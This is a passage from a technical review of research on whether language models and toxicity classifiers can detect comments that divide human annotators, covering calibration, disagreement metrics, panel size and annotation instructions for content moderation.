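To compare models with people, the researchers set aside each student's labels in turn. They called a text clear if the other two students agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not, then measured how often the models matched the student who had been set aside. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, the models matched that student about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, the rates were 81% and 65%.

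Three students choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so the 66% is how often a model matched the majority label on a text that divided the students. A platform cannot measure this rate for a new comment because it has no human labels for it, but it can check whether the models disagree with one another.

Nakamura and colleagues found that pairwise disagreement among the 13 models was roughly three times as high on texts where the students split as on texts where they were unanimous. It averaged 0.250 versus 0.075 in the more reliable tasks, and 0.239 versus 0.085 in the less reliable ones.

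However, the models were less divided than the students. Two dissenters among 13 models give a score of 0.26, whereas any two-to-one split among three students gives 0.44. This fits the worry that models will often agree on the majority label even when people do not. The models' average score of 0.25 on the divided texts also means that at most about half of those texts can have split the models seven to six, so a platform that flagged only those splits would miss the rest. A lower threshold would catch more, but the averages do not show how many false alarms it would cause.

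A further test with 165 crowd workers supports the link. Pairwise disagreement among the workers was 14 percentage points higher on the texts that most divided the models than on those that least divided them. It was 10 points higher on texts that had divided the students than on those that had not. The researchers chose texts from the two extremes of model disagreement, so the larger gap for the models does not show that they predict crowd disagreement better than the students do.

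These tasks also had written rules, which GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to draft. The students received no training and did not discuss difficult cases. Deciding whether a speech is about fiscal policy is mostly a matter of applying a definition, so the results may not carry over to insults and jokes, where values matter more.

### Repeated samples and stated estimates

Running one model repeatedly is easier than using several developers' models. Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs can also reveal ambiguity, though not consistently. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled for emotion by three to five people. They collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, ten at each of four temperatures, and compared the entropy of these answers with that of the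 human labels.

The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24, while RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47. The human labels are noisy because so few people labeled each comment, but this affected all five models. RoBERTa may have had an unfair advantage if any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data.

Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 did not improve the correlation, which went from 0.216 to 0.209. Inoshita and colleagues point out that people disagree because they differ in background and perception, while a higher temperature only makes one model's choices more random. Forty samples from the same model therefore resemble repeated guesses by one person more than the judgments of 40 people.

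The models did best on emotions that people usually express with obvious words. For gratitude, the correlation between the share of people who chose it and the share of model answers that included it was 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the model. For approval, which readers often have to infer, it was 0.10 to 0.15. Adjusting the models' answers with some human labels reduced the gap between the model and human distributions by up to 14%, but the best adjusted model was still much further from the human labels than RoBERTa was.

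Asking a model how people would divide works better than repeatedly asking it for the most likely label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods across 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. One was to ask ten times for the most likely human label and count the answers. The other was to ask once for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label. The stated percentage predicted the variance in human labels better in 95% of the comparisons.

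This estimate differs from the stated confidence that scored 0.61 in Wawer and Chudziak's experiment, where the agent reported how sure it was of its own verdict. It is cheaper than a panel because it needs only one call, and it gives the expected share as well as the spread. Ni and colleagues did not test whether it also outperforms disagreement among models from different developers.

Even stated percentages usually did worse than DeBERTa, a small language model that Ni and colleagues trained on the share of annotators who chose each label. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual variance for DeBERTa and for the best prompted model on each task.

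| What annotators judged | Best prompted model | DeBERTa trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The comparison is biased towards the prompted models, because each of their figures is the best of many settings and an operator without human labels would not know which setting to choose. They clearly won only on preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of judgement that reward models learn from. DeBERTa was almost useless there, so human labels do not guarantee a good predictor.

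For ordinary chat models, which developers tune on human preferences, writing out their reasoning before answering brought the stated percentages closer to the human ones in about 70% of comparisons. Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than comparable chat models on comments that strongly divided people. They came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 comparisons, and making them reason for longer did not reliably help.

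Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and its chat counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model treated the labelling rules as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took account of people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may have caused this difference, though the comparison does not prove it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so a platform would need to repeat the test on current ones.

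### Mistakes that models share

Disagreement among models cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If every model on a panel labels the joke about deaf people harmless, the system does not escalate it to a human, even if deaf readers find it offensive.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four datasets of harmful content. They counted "ghost predictions", in which a model chose a label that none of a comment's human annotators had chosen. The models were generally less certain when annotators disagreed more, which supports using model uncertainty to decide when to defer to humans. But this relationship was weaker in datasets with many ghost predictions. The larger models mostly made fewer ghost predictions than the smaller ones but were more confident in them. A platform that escalated only low-confidence cases would therefore miss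 some ghost predictions.

They also examined which annotators each model most resembled, based on how well its predictions fitted their labels. In most comparisons, about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. If similarity were unrelated to demographics, both figures should be near 25%. The first group had only 169 men, so its shortfall of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

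The figures were nearly identical for all four models, which came from two developers. Lai and colleagues suspect the cause is bias in the text all the models were trained on. If so, adding another developer's model to a panel may not add the missing perspective. But the study described each annotator with only three numbers, which could also make different models look alike. The largest model had eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the most capable models.

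### Giving models examples of people's labels

Language models predict human disagreement better when they have examples of the annotators' own labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted human labels for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both.

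The two best systems overall were large language models whose prompts included an annotator's past labels. They predicted how each person would label a new text, then combined the predictions into a distribution. For sarcasm, the winning system's average distance from the human distribution was 0.75, compared with 1.17 for a baseline that gave every text the most common distribution. For irony, the distances were 0.42 and 0.52. The winning team found examples of each person's labels greatly improved its results, while demographic details made almost no difference.

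A smaller system based on BERT beat both of them at predicting individual labels on the two smallest datasets, each with 500 items and the same four annotators. All three systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which few platforms would have. The competition did not test any system on new annotators.

One entry used a method similar to Wawer and Chudziak's. A language model wrote 128 explanations for each pair of sentences, and the system grouped those that implied one another. It then used the text and the entropy of the groups to predict the distribution of human labels. The entry tied for first place in predicting distributions on the one dataset it entered. Explanations can therefore contain useful information about disagreement, but this system also learned from human label distributions.

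A platform that starts with no comments labeled by more than one person could use disagreement among language models from different developers to choose which comments several people should label, then train a small model on those labels. It should also have several people label a random sample of the comments on which the language models agree. Otherwise, neither the platform nor the small model would learn about comments that divide people but not language models.

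## Whether model confidence already reveals disagreement

Most platforms already run a classifier that gives each comment a probability of being toxic. If that probability is near 0.5 for comments that divide people and near 0 or 1 for the rest, the platform can send the least confident cases to moderators and would gain little from a separate disagreement predictor, a model of each annotator, or a panel of language models. Published results on this method range from worse than guessing to fairly good, partly because developers train classifiers on different kinds of labels.

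### Why the training target matters

A classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that label. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, and let q be the classifier's probability for "attack". If the training target is the label distribution, the loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7, whereas if the target is the majority label, the loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. A classifier trained on label distributions should therefore output about 0.5 when annotators split evenly, but training on majority labels does not push a classifier towards that output.

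*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one randomly drawn annotator's vote per example, with a new draw on each pass through the data, gives the same expected loss as training on the whole distribution. In the example, the loss is −log q for seven votes in ten and −log(1 − q) for the other three, which averages to the formula above. Single votes therefore preserve the information that is lost when they are replaced with their majority. By the same reasoning, a platform with only one moderator's verdict per comment could train a classifier that estimates vote shares. It would need many similar comments judged by different moderators, and would have to stop training before the network memorised individual verdicts.

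Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained the same kind of small network on majority labels and on the distribution of annotators' labels, then correlated the entropy of its output with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Training on distributions raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.28 for pairs of sentences, where annotators had judged whether one followed from the other, from 0.35 to 0.49 for photographs, and by 24% for judgements of politeness. Accuracy improved on the sentence pairs and stayed about the same on the other two datasets.

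In Singh and colleagues' results, training on distributions brought the outputs about 20% closer to the human labels on average, not 32% as they state. The improvement was 32% for the photographs but only 13% and 16% for the two text datasets. Even the better correlation for sentence pairs is low. Noise in the human scores explains little of this, because each pair had 100 annotators. The dataset's small size, about 3,000 pairs, may explain more.

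Alies and colleagues made a similar comparison with three larger language models. The table gives the correlation between the entropy of each model's output and the entropy of the annotators' labels.

| Training | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, one model | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Majority labels, average of several models | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Label distributions, one model | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 |

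They also used the scores to sort texts into ambiguous and unambiguous, counting nearly every text with any dissent as ambiguous. The ordinary classifier put 43.6% of texts in the wrong group, compared with 37.4% for the one trained on distributions. Putting every text in each dataset's larger group would have been wrong about 45% of the time, so the ordinary classifier's confidence was almost useless for sorting them. Texts in two of the datasets had only about three annotators each, which limits how well any method could do.

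The choice of uncertainty method also changed which texts a reviewer would see. Alies and colleagues compared the 100 film-review sentences that each of three methods rated most uncertain. Only 18 sentences were on all three lists, although the methods used the same language model and majority labels.

### Calibration against the majority label

Developers often cite calibration as evidence that a classifier's confidence can be trusted. But a classifier that predicts human votes perfectly will appear badly calibrated if they measure calibration against majority labels. Suppose it outputs 0.7 for every comment that seven of ten annotators labeled an attack. The majority label for all these comments is "attack", so the classifier is right every time with a stated confidence of 70%. The standard measure of calibration counts this as an error of 0.3.

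*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on sentence pairs with 100 annotators each. It compared the language model RoBERTa with an imaginary classifier that output the exact distribution of human votes. RoBERTa had a calibration error of 0.14 and the imaginary classifier had 0.25, so RoBERTa scored better on the standard measure even though it was worse at predicting the votes.

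Temperature scaling is a common correction that divides all of a model's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. It reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human distribution only from 0.26 to 0.22. Predicting 0.9 when the true share of votes is 0.7 gives a distance of 0.2. The correction reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number that matched the human votes almost exactly. A vendor's claim of good calibration is therefore weak evidence that its classifier can find contested comments, unless the vendor tested the classifier against the votes on each comment.

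Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that one distribution cannot represent both human disagreement and a classifier's uncertainty about its own answer. They recommend using the classifier's output to represent the expected human votes and estimating the chance of error separately, for example with a second model. This partly supports using model confidence to detect disagreement, because a classifier trained on votes would need no separate disagreement predictor, though it would still need a separate estimate of its own errors.

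### An audit of a cheap general model

Many platforms will buy a general model that answers questions about any text instead of training a classifier. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether the confidence of one such model reveals disagreement. The model, anonymised as "System One", returns a probability for each yes-or-no question and costs about $0.000025 per comment.

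The test used 142,658 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which records the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. The sample contained extra comments with shares between 0.2 and 0.8. The task was to find the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, measured by entropy.

Yadav compared two signals from the same model call. The first was how close the model's toxicity probability p was to 0.5, calculated as 1 − |2p − 1|. The second was the average entropy of the model's six answers about whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity.

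For example, 59% of annotators called the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" toxic. The model's probability was 0.96, so the first signal is only 0.08 out of 1. If its six other answers were 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, their average entropy would be 0.65 bits, and the second signal would flag the comment. Yadav calls this signal "decomposition-spread", but it measures the average uncertainty of the answers, not how far apart they are. If the model were certain that a comment was an insult and that it was not a threat, the two answers would be far apart but add almost nothing to the score.

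The model's confidence predicted annotator disagreement with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the six sub-questions reached 0.75. The model was not unusually bad at recognising toxic comments. On a small set of 56 comments, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for 14 far more expensive models, only one of which was significantly better. Random variation in the model's answers does not explain the low AUROC for confidence either, since the answers barely changed when Yadav repeated the questions.

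A simple classifier based on word counts did much better, with an AUROC of 0.70 from its confidence alone, even though it learned from majority labels. This is probably because word counts cannot separate comments that use similar words but have different majority labels, which pulls the classifier's output towards the middle. Baan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a model's limited capacity can make its probabilities reflect some human variation by accident. The training target matters, but the confidence of a classifier trained on majority labels can still reveal some disagreement.

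#### Toxicity classifiers compared with general models

Yadav also compared several models on 435 comments. The general models were System One and gpt-oss-120b, an open language model. The others were toxicity classifiers, including Google's Perspective and two versions of the open-source Detoxify. The table gives the AUROC for finding high-disagreement comments.

| Model | Trained for toxicity on | Confidence | Six sub-questions |
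|---|---|---|---|
| System One | General model | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Detoxify, original version | Wikipedia comments | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| HateBERT | Civil Comments | 0.700 | Not tested |
| Perspective | Civil Comments | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The results for Perspective and the "unbiased" Detoxify are the best evidence that confidence alone can reveal disagreement, because sub-questions made both worse. But the classifiers trained on Civil Comments may have learned from the comments Yadav used to test them, so they would probably score lower on new comments. The original Detoxify is a fairer test, and its lead over the general models' confidence was smaller.

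System One's gain in AUROC from the sub-questions also shrank, from 0.29 on the full sample to 0.045 on these 435 comments. If about a quarter of the comments counted as high-disagreement, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the smaller gain could be partly due to chance. Yadav notes that the scores depend on the mix of comments in the test, which makes 0.75 a poor guide to the score a platform would get on its own traffic.

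#### Miscalibration may hide a useful signal

System One's confidence may have failed because of how the audit converted it into an uncertainty score. The model greatly overestimated toxicity. In a random sample of ordinary comments, an average of only 49% of annotators had called a comment toxic when the model gave it a probability of 0.97. The formula 1 − |2p − 1| gives these comments an uncertainty score of 0.06, although many of them may have divided people.

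A platform could correct this by recalibrating the model, using labelled comments to learn what share of annotators each output corresponds to. An output of 0.97 would then become about 0.49, and the same formula would give a score of 0.98. Yadav recalibrated the model and reported how the corrected score affected costs, but not how well it found disagreement. The result of 0.46 therefore shows that closeness to a raw output of 0.5 is a bad signal for this model, but not that the model's toxicity probability contains no information about disagreement.

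This also weakens the case for sub-questions. If contested comments tend to have high toxicity scores, the six answers may predict disagreement partly because they also rise with toxicity. Ranking comments by the recalibrated score would test this without extra questions.

#### Which sub-questions work

The choice of sub-questions made a large difference. Yadav also asked whether each comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person. The average entropy of these three answers had an AUROC of only 0.52. Every set of three questions from the original six did better, with an average of 0.72, so the low score was not due to the number of questions.

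The six successful questions match categories that Civil Comments annotators had also labelled. They may have worked because they closely matched how those annotators understood toxicity. A platform with a different policy would have to find its own questions and check them on comments with several human labels.

The method failed on 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset. The same six questions predicted disagreement with an AUROC of only 0.52, although the model still distinguished hateful comments from others with an AUROC of 0.81. Yadav attributes the failure to the change of task, because questions about kinds of toxicity may not cover what people disagree about in hate speech. That is plausible, but confirming it would require showing that questions written for hate speech restore the result. Until then, the finding rests on one commercial model and one dataset, in a single-author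 preprint.

### Why confidence did better on cost

Yadav then tested which comments a platform should send to moderators to reduce its costs. He assumed the same costs as in the earlier example of Chow's rule: 5 for a missed toxic comment, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. Each result is the area under a curve of cost against coverage, so lower is better.

| How the system chose comments for review | Area |
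|---|---|
| Best possible ranking | 0.417 |
| Raw confidence, least confident first | 0.504 |
| Recalibrated probability, highest expected cost first | 0.505 |
| Six sub-questions, highest entropy first | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated probability, closest to 0.5 first | 0.554 |

Raw confidence was the worst signal for finding disagreement, yet it achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random order, while the sub-questions achieved almost none. Yadav attributes this result to a coincidence, rather than to confidence measuring the risk of a bad decision.

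With these costs, removing a comment becomes better than leaving it up once its probability of being toxic exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17. The model overestimates toxicity, so a raw output of 0.5 corresponds to a recalibrated probability of only 0.24. The comments on which the model seemed least confident were therefore close to this threshold. Ranking comments by the distance of their recalibrated probabilities from 1/6 gave the same area, 0.504. Ranking them by closeness to 0.5, which should pick out evenly split comments, did worse than random because reviewing those comments saves nothing at these costs.

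Yadav tried 15 combinations of penalties, and the coincidence held in 12. Raw confidence beat the sub-questions whenever missing a toxic comment was penalized at least three times as heavily as a wrongful removal, and lost in the other three combinations, where the penalty was only twice as heavy. Another model could be miscalibrated differently, so a platform should recalibrate its probabilities and calculate the expected penalty directly.

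This result supports escalating by decision risk only if the aim is to reduce loss. The test used the annotators' votes to calculate the loss from each automatic decision and assumed that human review would settle each case. It could not measure any benefit from having people discuss comments specifically because they divide the public.

### Questions with several correct answers

The same problem arises for language models when a question has more than one correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give the example of naming a princess in *Frozen*. They estimated the correct distribution of answers from how often each fact occurs in Wikipedia, which gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They measured a model's error as the distance between its distribution of answers and this one.

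Several common uncertainty estimates, including the variation among a model's answers and the disagreement among three models, ranked the models' errors well on questions with one correct answer. They scored 0.69 to 0.91 on a scale that works like AUROC. On two datasets of questions with several answers, the scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.67.

Tomov and colleagues prove that a model's output distribution alone cannot distinguish annotator disagreement from model error. Suppose a model gives a comment a 50% chance of being called toxic. That estimate is exactly right if people split evenly, but badly wrong if everyone would call the comment toxic. The output is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can tell them apart.

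Using several models does not remove the difficulty, because they can disagree strongly even when their combined prediction has no error. If one model gives an answer a probability of 100% and another gives it 0%, their average of 50% is exactly right when people split evenly.

These experiments measured whether uncertainty reveals a model's error, not whether it reveals human disagreement, and they used Wikipedia counts rather than votes as the standard. They matter for moderation because a moderator cannot tell from a flag based on low confidence whether people are divided or the model lacks information.

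*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested more directly whether uncertainty can identify ambiguous questions. One example is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, six standard uncertainty scores had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.55 on a dataset with human labels for ambiguity. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations reached 0.71 and 0.73.

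The model's internal state therefore contained information about ambiguity that its uncertainty scores mostly did not reflect. This favours training a separate predictor, even for a team that already has a capable model. The classifiers' advantage disappeared on a larger set of trivia questions, where they scored 0.54 and 0.56 and the uncertainty scores did about as well. A language model produced the ambiguity labels for that set, so they may have been less reliable.

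Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that an estimate of ambiguity helps predict when a model's answer is wrong. They scored these predictions on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. For the language model Qwen3-14B, adding the ambiguity estimate raised the score of one common uncertainty measure from 0.421 to 0.513. With all six measures combined, it raised the score only from 0.555 to 0.571. They chose their settings on the same questions they used for these results, so the real gains may be smaller. Even so, the results suggest that a system that escalates likely errors could also benefit from an estimate of ambiguity.

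### An experiment to separate the views

The most useful experiment would train the same language model on the same comments with three different targets: majority labels, the share of annotators who chose each label, and disagreement scores. Each test comment would need at least 20 votes, because noise from smaller panels could hide differences between the three resulting models.

If the model trained on vote shares did as well as the one trained on disagreement, a platform would need only a classifier fitted to votes. The researchers could then repeat the test with annotators who read the whole thread and a model that reads only the comment. By Raghu and colleagues' theorem, predicting disagreement directly should work better in that setting.

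The experiment should also include a general model, recalibrated on a few hundred labelled comments, with and without sub-questions. If recalibration alone closed most of the gap that Yadav found, platforms could avoid both the extra questions and the cost of training a new model. The researchers should test every signal on a second platform with a different policy. They should report both how well each signal finds disagreement and how much it reduces costs at equal coverage, because a signal could do better on one measure and worse on the other, as System One's confidence did.

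## Whether predicted disagreement means the input is contested

A predictor could match the disagreement among past annotators perfectly and still send moderators comments that aren't really contested, because annotators can also disagree through inattention or vague instructions. If half of a panel thought that "toxic" covered all swearing and the other half did not, a model trained on their labels will flag comments that contain swear words, even though one more sentence in the instructions would have settled most of them.

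### What a small panel can reveal

Chance affects the scores of ten-person panels, and it affects those of smaller panels much more. If a population is evenly split over whether a comment is toxic, three random annotators will all agree 25% of the time (0.5³ + 0.5³). If 90% of the population would call the comment toxic, three random annotators will split 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³).

Nearly settled comments usually outnumber evenly split ones, which makes the false alarms worse. Suppose 100 comments divide people evenly and 1,000 divide them nine to one. Panels of three would split on about 75 of the first group and 270 of the second, so more than three-quarters of the splits would be on comments that nine in ten people agree about. Every split is two to one, so all 345 comments have the same disagreement score and no threshold can separate them.

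Real data show a similar pattern. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 sentence pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. Counts in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) imply that more than 80 of the 100 new annotators chose the same label for roughly a sixth of these pairs. No label reached 60 votes on about 38% of the pairs.

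One pair went from a three-to-two split to 97 votes against 3. If 97% of people really agree, fewer than one in a hundred panels of five annotators will have two or more dissenters, but a dataset with thousands of pairs will contain some. Chance may not explain every change, because the new annotators also went through several rounds of screening and training.

### Correcting for the number of labels

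The number of labels also affects average pairwise disagreement, which compares two random draws from a panel's labels. With n labels, both draws pick the same annotator's label with probability 1/n, and a label cannot differ from itself. Otherwise the draws come from two annotators, who differ with the true probability D. The average score is therefore

(1 − 1/n) × D.

| Labels per comment | Population split 50/50 | 70/30 | 90/10 |
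|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

A comment that splits annotators evenly gets an average score of 0.33 with three labels, while one that splits them seven to three averages 0.38 with ten labels. A platform that ranked them by raw score would, on average, put the more divisive comment lower. Multiplying each score by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of labels, removes this bias, and Zhang and Çöltekin's variance already includes the correction. Villate-Castillo and colleagues' score has no equally simple fix. With ten annotators, an evenly split comment averages about 0.75 on their scale instead of 1.

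The correction does not reduce noise. With three labels, the corrected score can only be 0 or 0.67, and a comment with one label has no score.

The number of annotators per input often varies by design. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a toxicity dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit that has 1.8 million comments, each labeled by four to ten annotators. Its creators gave the most uncertain comments to more people. Raw scores would therefore underestimate disagreement least on the comments that already looked disputed, and a model trained on them might partly learn to predict which comments received extra labels.

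### Separating inconsistency from stable differences

Some people also label the same comment differently at different times. Gordon's group define a person's "primary label" as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same comment repeatedly and attentively. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, estimates how people's labels would be split if everyone gave their primary label.

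The estimate comes from people who labelled the same comment more than once, often because the task repeated some questions to check attention. Let f be the probability that a person gives a label other than their primary one on a given reading. Two readings by the same person then produce different labels with probability 2f(1 − f). On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f = 0.176.

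If s is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives

s = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f).

For a six-to-four split, s = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65. Inconsistency made the comment look slightly more divided than it was, but about a third of people would still disagree with the majority.

Gordon and colleagues used these estimates to re-examine how well classifiers perform. They imagined a classifier that always predicts the majority label, and so scores perfectly against majority labels. The table shows how it scores against individual annotators' labels.

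| Task | All individual labels | After removing inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (AUROC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

A real toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 when its answers were compared with individuals' labels, because no single answer can match both sides of a dispute. For a hypothetical toxicity classifier, removing inconsistency recovers only about an eighth of the loss, which suggests most of the disagreement in this dataset is stable.

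That fraction depends on the estimate of f. A second method, which predicts each person's labels from those of similar annotators and needs no repeated labels, put the imaginary classifier's AUROC at 0.806, recovering more than a third of the loss. This method probably overestimates inconsistency. On 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, it estimated f at 0.136, compared with an observed value of 0.101 and an estimate of 0.112 from repeated labels. The figures for credibility, word meanings and photographs rely on this less accurate method.

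The deconvolution can also erase real minority opinions. If the share of annotators who dissent is below the estimated f, the formula sets that share to zero. This would remove the label of an annotator who objects because a comment targets her, along with the label of one who clicked the wrong button.

A stable label doesn't prove there is a real dispute either. An annotator who always takes "toxic" to mean "contains swearing" will give the same label on every reading, so the deconvolution will keep it. Repeated labels can show that an annotator is consistent, but the platform still has to check whether they understood the task as intended.

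Annotators who label the same item differently on different occasions are not always careless. A fact checker, for example, may notice different parts of an article on different days. Such inconsistency is common. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu et al., 2020) cites a review of 17 crowdsourced sentiment datasets in which annotators' agreement with themselves never exceeded an alpha of 0.8 and sometimes fell below 0.5.

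An annotator's habits are hard to see in a single label. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written a given label and explanation. It was right about 57% of the time from one example and 96.4% of the time from averages of 50 examples, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of these habits concern writing, such as the length of explanations, so the result is stronger evidence of a stable style than of stable judgements. It still suggests that a platform should check an annotator's record before dismissing an unusual label as a mistake.

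### Sorting disagreements by cause

Disagreement scores are almost no help in identifying why annotators disagreed about the tweets Sandri and colleagues studied. The mix of causes was nearly the same for three-to-two and four-to-one splits, with subjectivity accounting for 66% and 67% respectively.

The main causes also vary by task. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted disagreements over 450 sentence pairs into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. About 68% of the causes they assigned were uncertainty about what the sentences meant, 20% were gaps in the guidelines and 12% were annotators' habits, such as overlooking a small addition to a sentence. Xu and Jurgens point out that Sandri and colleagues validated their categories on only one task, offensive language detection.

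A split can also mean that every annotator is unsure. In one sentence pair, a man nods after someone says, "It's absurd", and annotators must decide whether it follows that he agrees. The vote was 63 for "follows", 35 for "neither" and 2 for "contradicts". Each annotator may have thought that the man probably agreed, with some choosing "follows" and others the more cautious "neither". In another pair, the answer depends on whether the sentence refers to the time before or after a product's release, so annotators could each be certain and still choose different labels. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest sliding scales, multiple labels or written explanations to tell these cases apart.

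Ambiguous text doesn't always divide annotators. In one example, 82 of 100 annotators accepted that if "technological advances" come in waves, then advances in electronics do too, although the sentence could refer to other technologies. The position paper *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in the text itself, which could find ambiguous inputs even when annotators settle on the same reading.

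Annotators can help explain their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxicity judgements, they marked each disagreement as an error, a difference between equally correct answers, a consequence of an earlier disagreement, or none of these. For example, two people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may answer later questions differently for that reason alone, so a system that adds up disagreement over several questions could count one dispute more than once.

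#### Predicting the cause

These studies give little evidence that a model can predict why people disagree. Sandri and colleagues found that an offensive-language classifier's performance on tweets varied with the likely cause of disagreement. Its F1 score was 75.7 when the likely cause was swearing, 65.0 for personal bias and 63.7 for sarcasm. But they did not train a model to identify the cause.

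A model would also need reliable examples of each cause of disagreement, but even specialists often disagreed about which cause applied. Two linguists who classified 200 of the tweets by cause had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jiang and de Marneffe's two annotators reached an alpha of 0.69.

Jiang and de Marneffe trained a model to flag disputed sentence pairs, using "Complicated" as a fourth label. Its F1 score on that label was 62 overall, 68 on pairs with 100 annotators and 60 on pairs with five. They conclude that 100 annotations give a clearer signal, but the difference may come from the mix of examples, since about two-thirds of the pairs with 100 annotators were "Complicated", compared with one-third of the others. If the test set had the same mix, labelling every pair "Complicated" would have scored about 50 on the pairs with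 five annotators and about 81 on the pairs with 100, which would mean the model did worse than this trivial rule on the pairs with the most reliable labels.

They suspect that "Complicated" was hard to learn because it combines too many unrelated causes. Their alternative was to predict every label that a substantial minority would choose. This would show a reviewer what people disagree about, though the reviewer would still have to work out why.

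### Instructions that invite or suppress personal judgement

Instructions can create or remove most of the disagreement that a predictor learns. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed rules to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but was given only a short definition.

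| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa adjusts agreement for chance. The detailed rules reduced the average disagreement rate by about three-quarters, from 26.1% in the personal group to 6.3%. The short definition made no useful difference. People who received it also tended to disagree about the same tweets as the personal group, which suggests they filled gaps in the definition with their own views.

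A predictor trained on the personal group's labels would therefore flag many tweets that annotators agree on when they have the detailed rules. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the platform wants to know. If moderators enforce a written policy, a tweet is contested if people who know the policy still disagree about it, so the detailed-rules labels are the relevant ones. If the platform wants to know which removals will anger its users, it needs their personal views.

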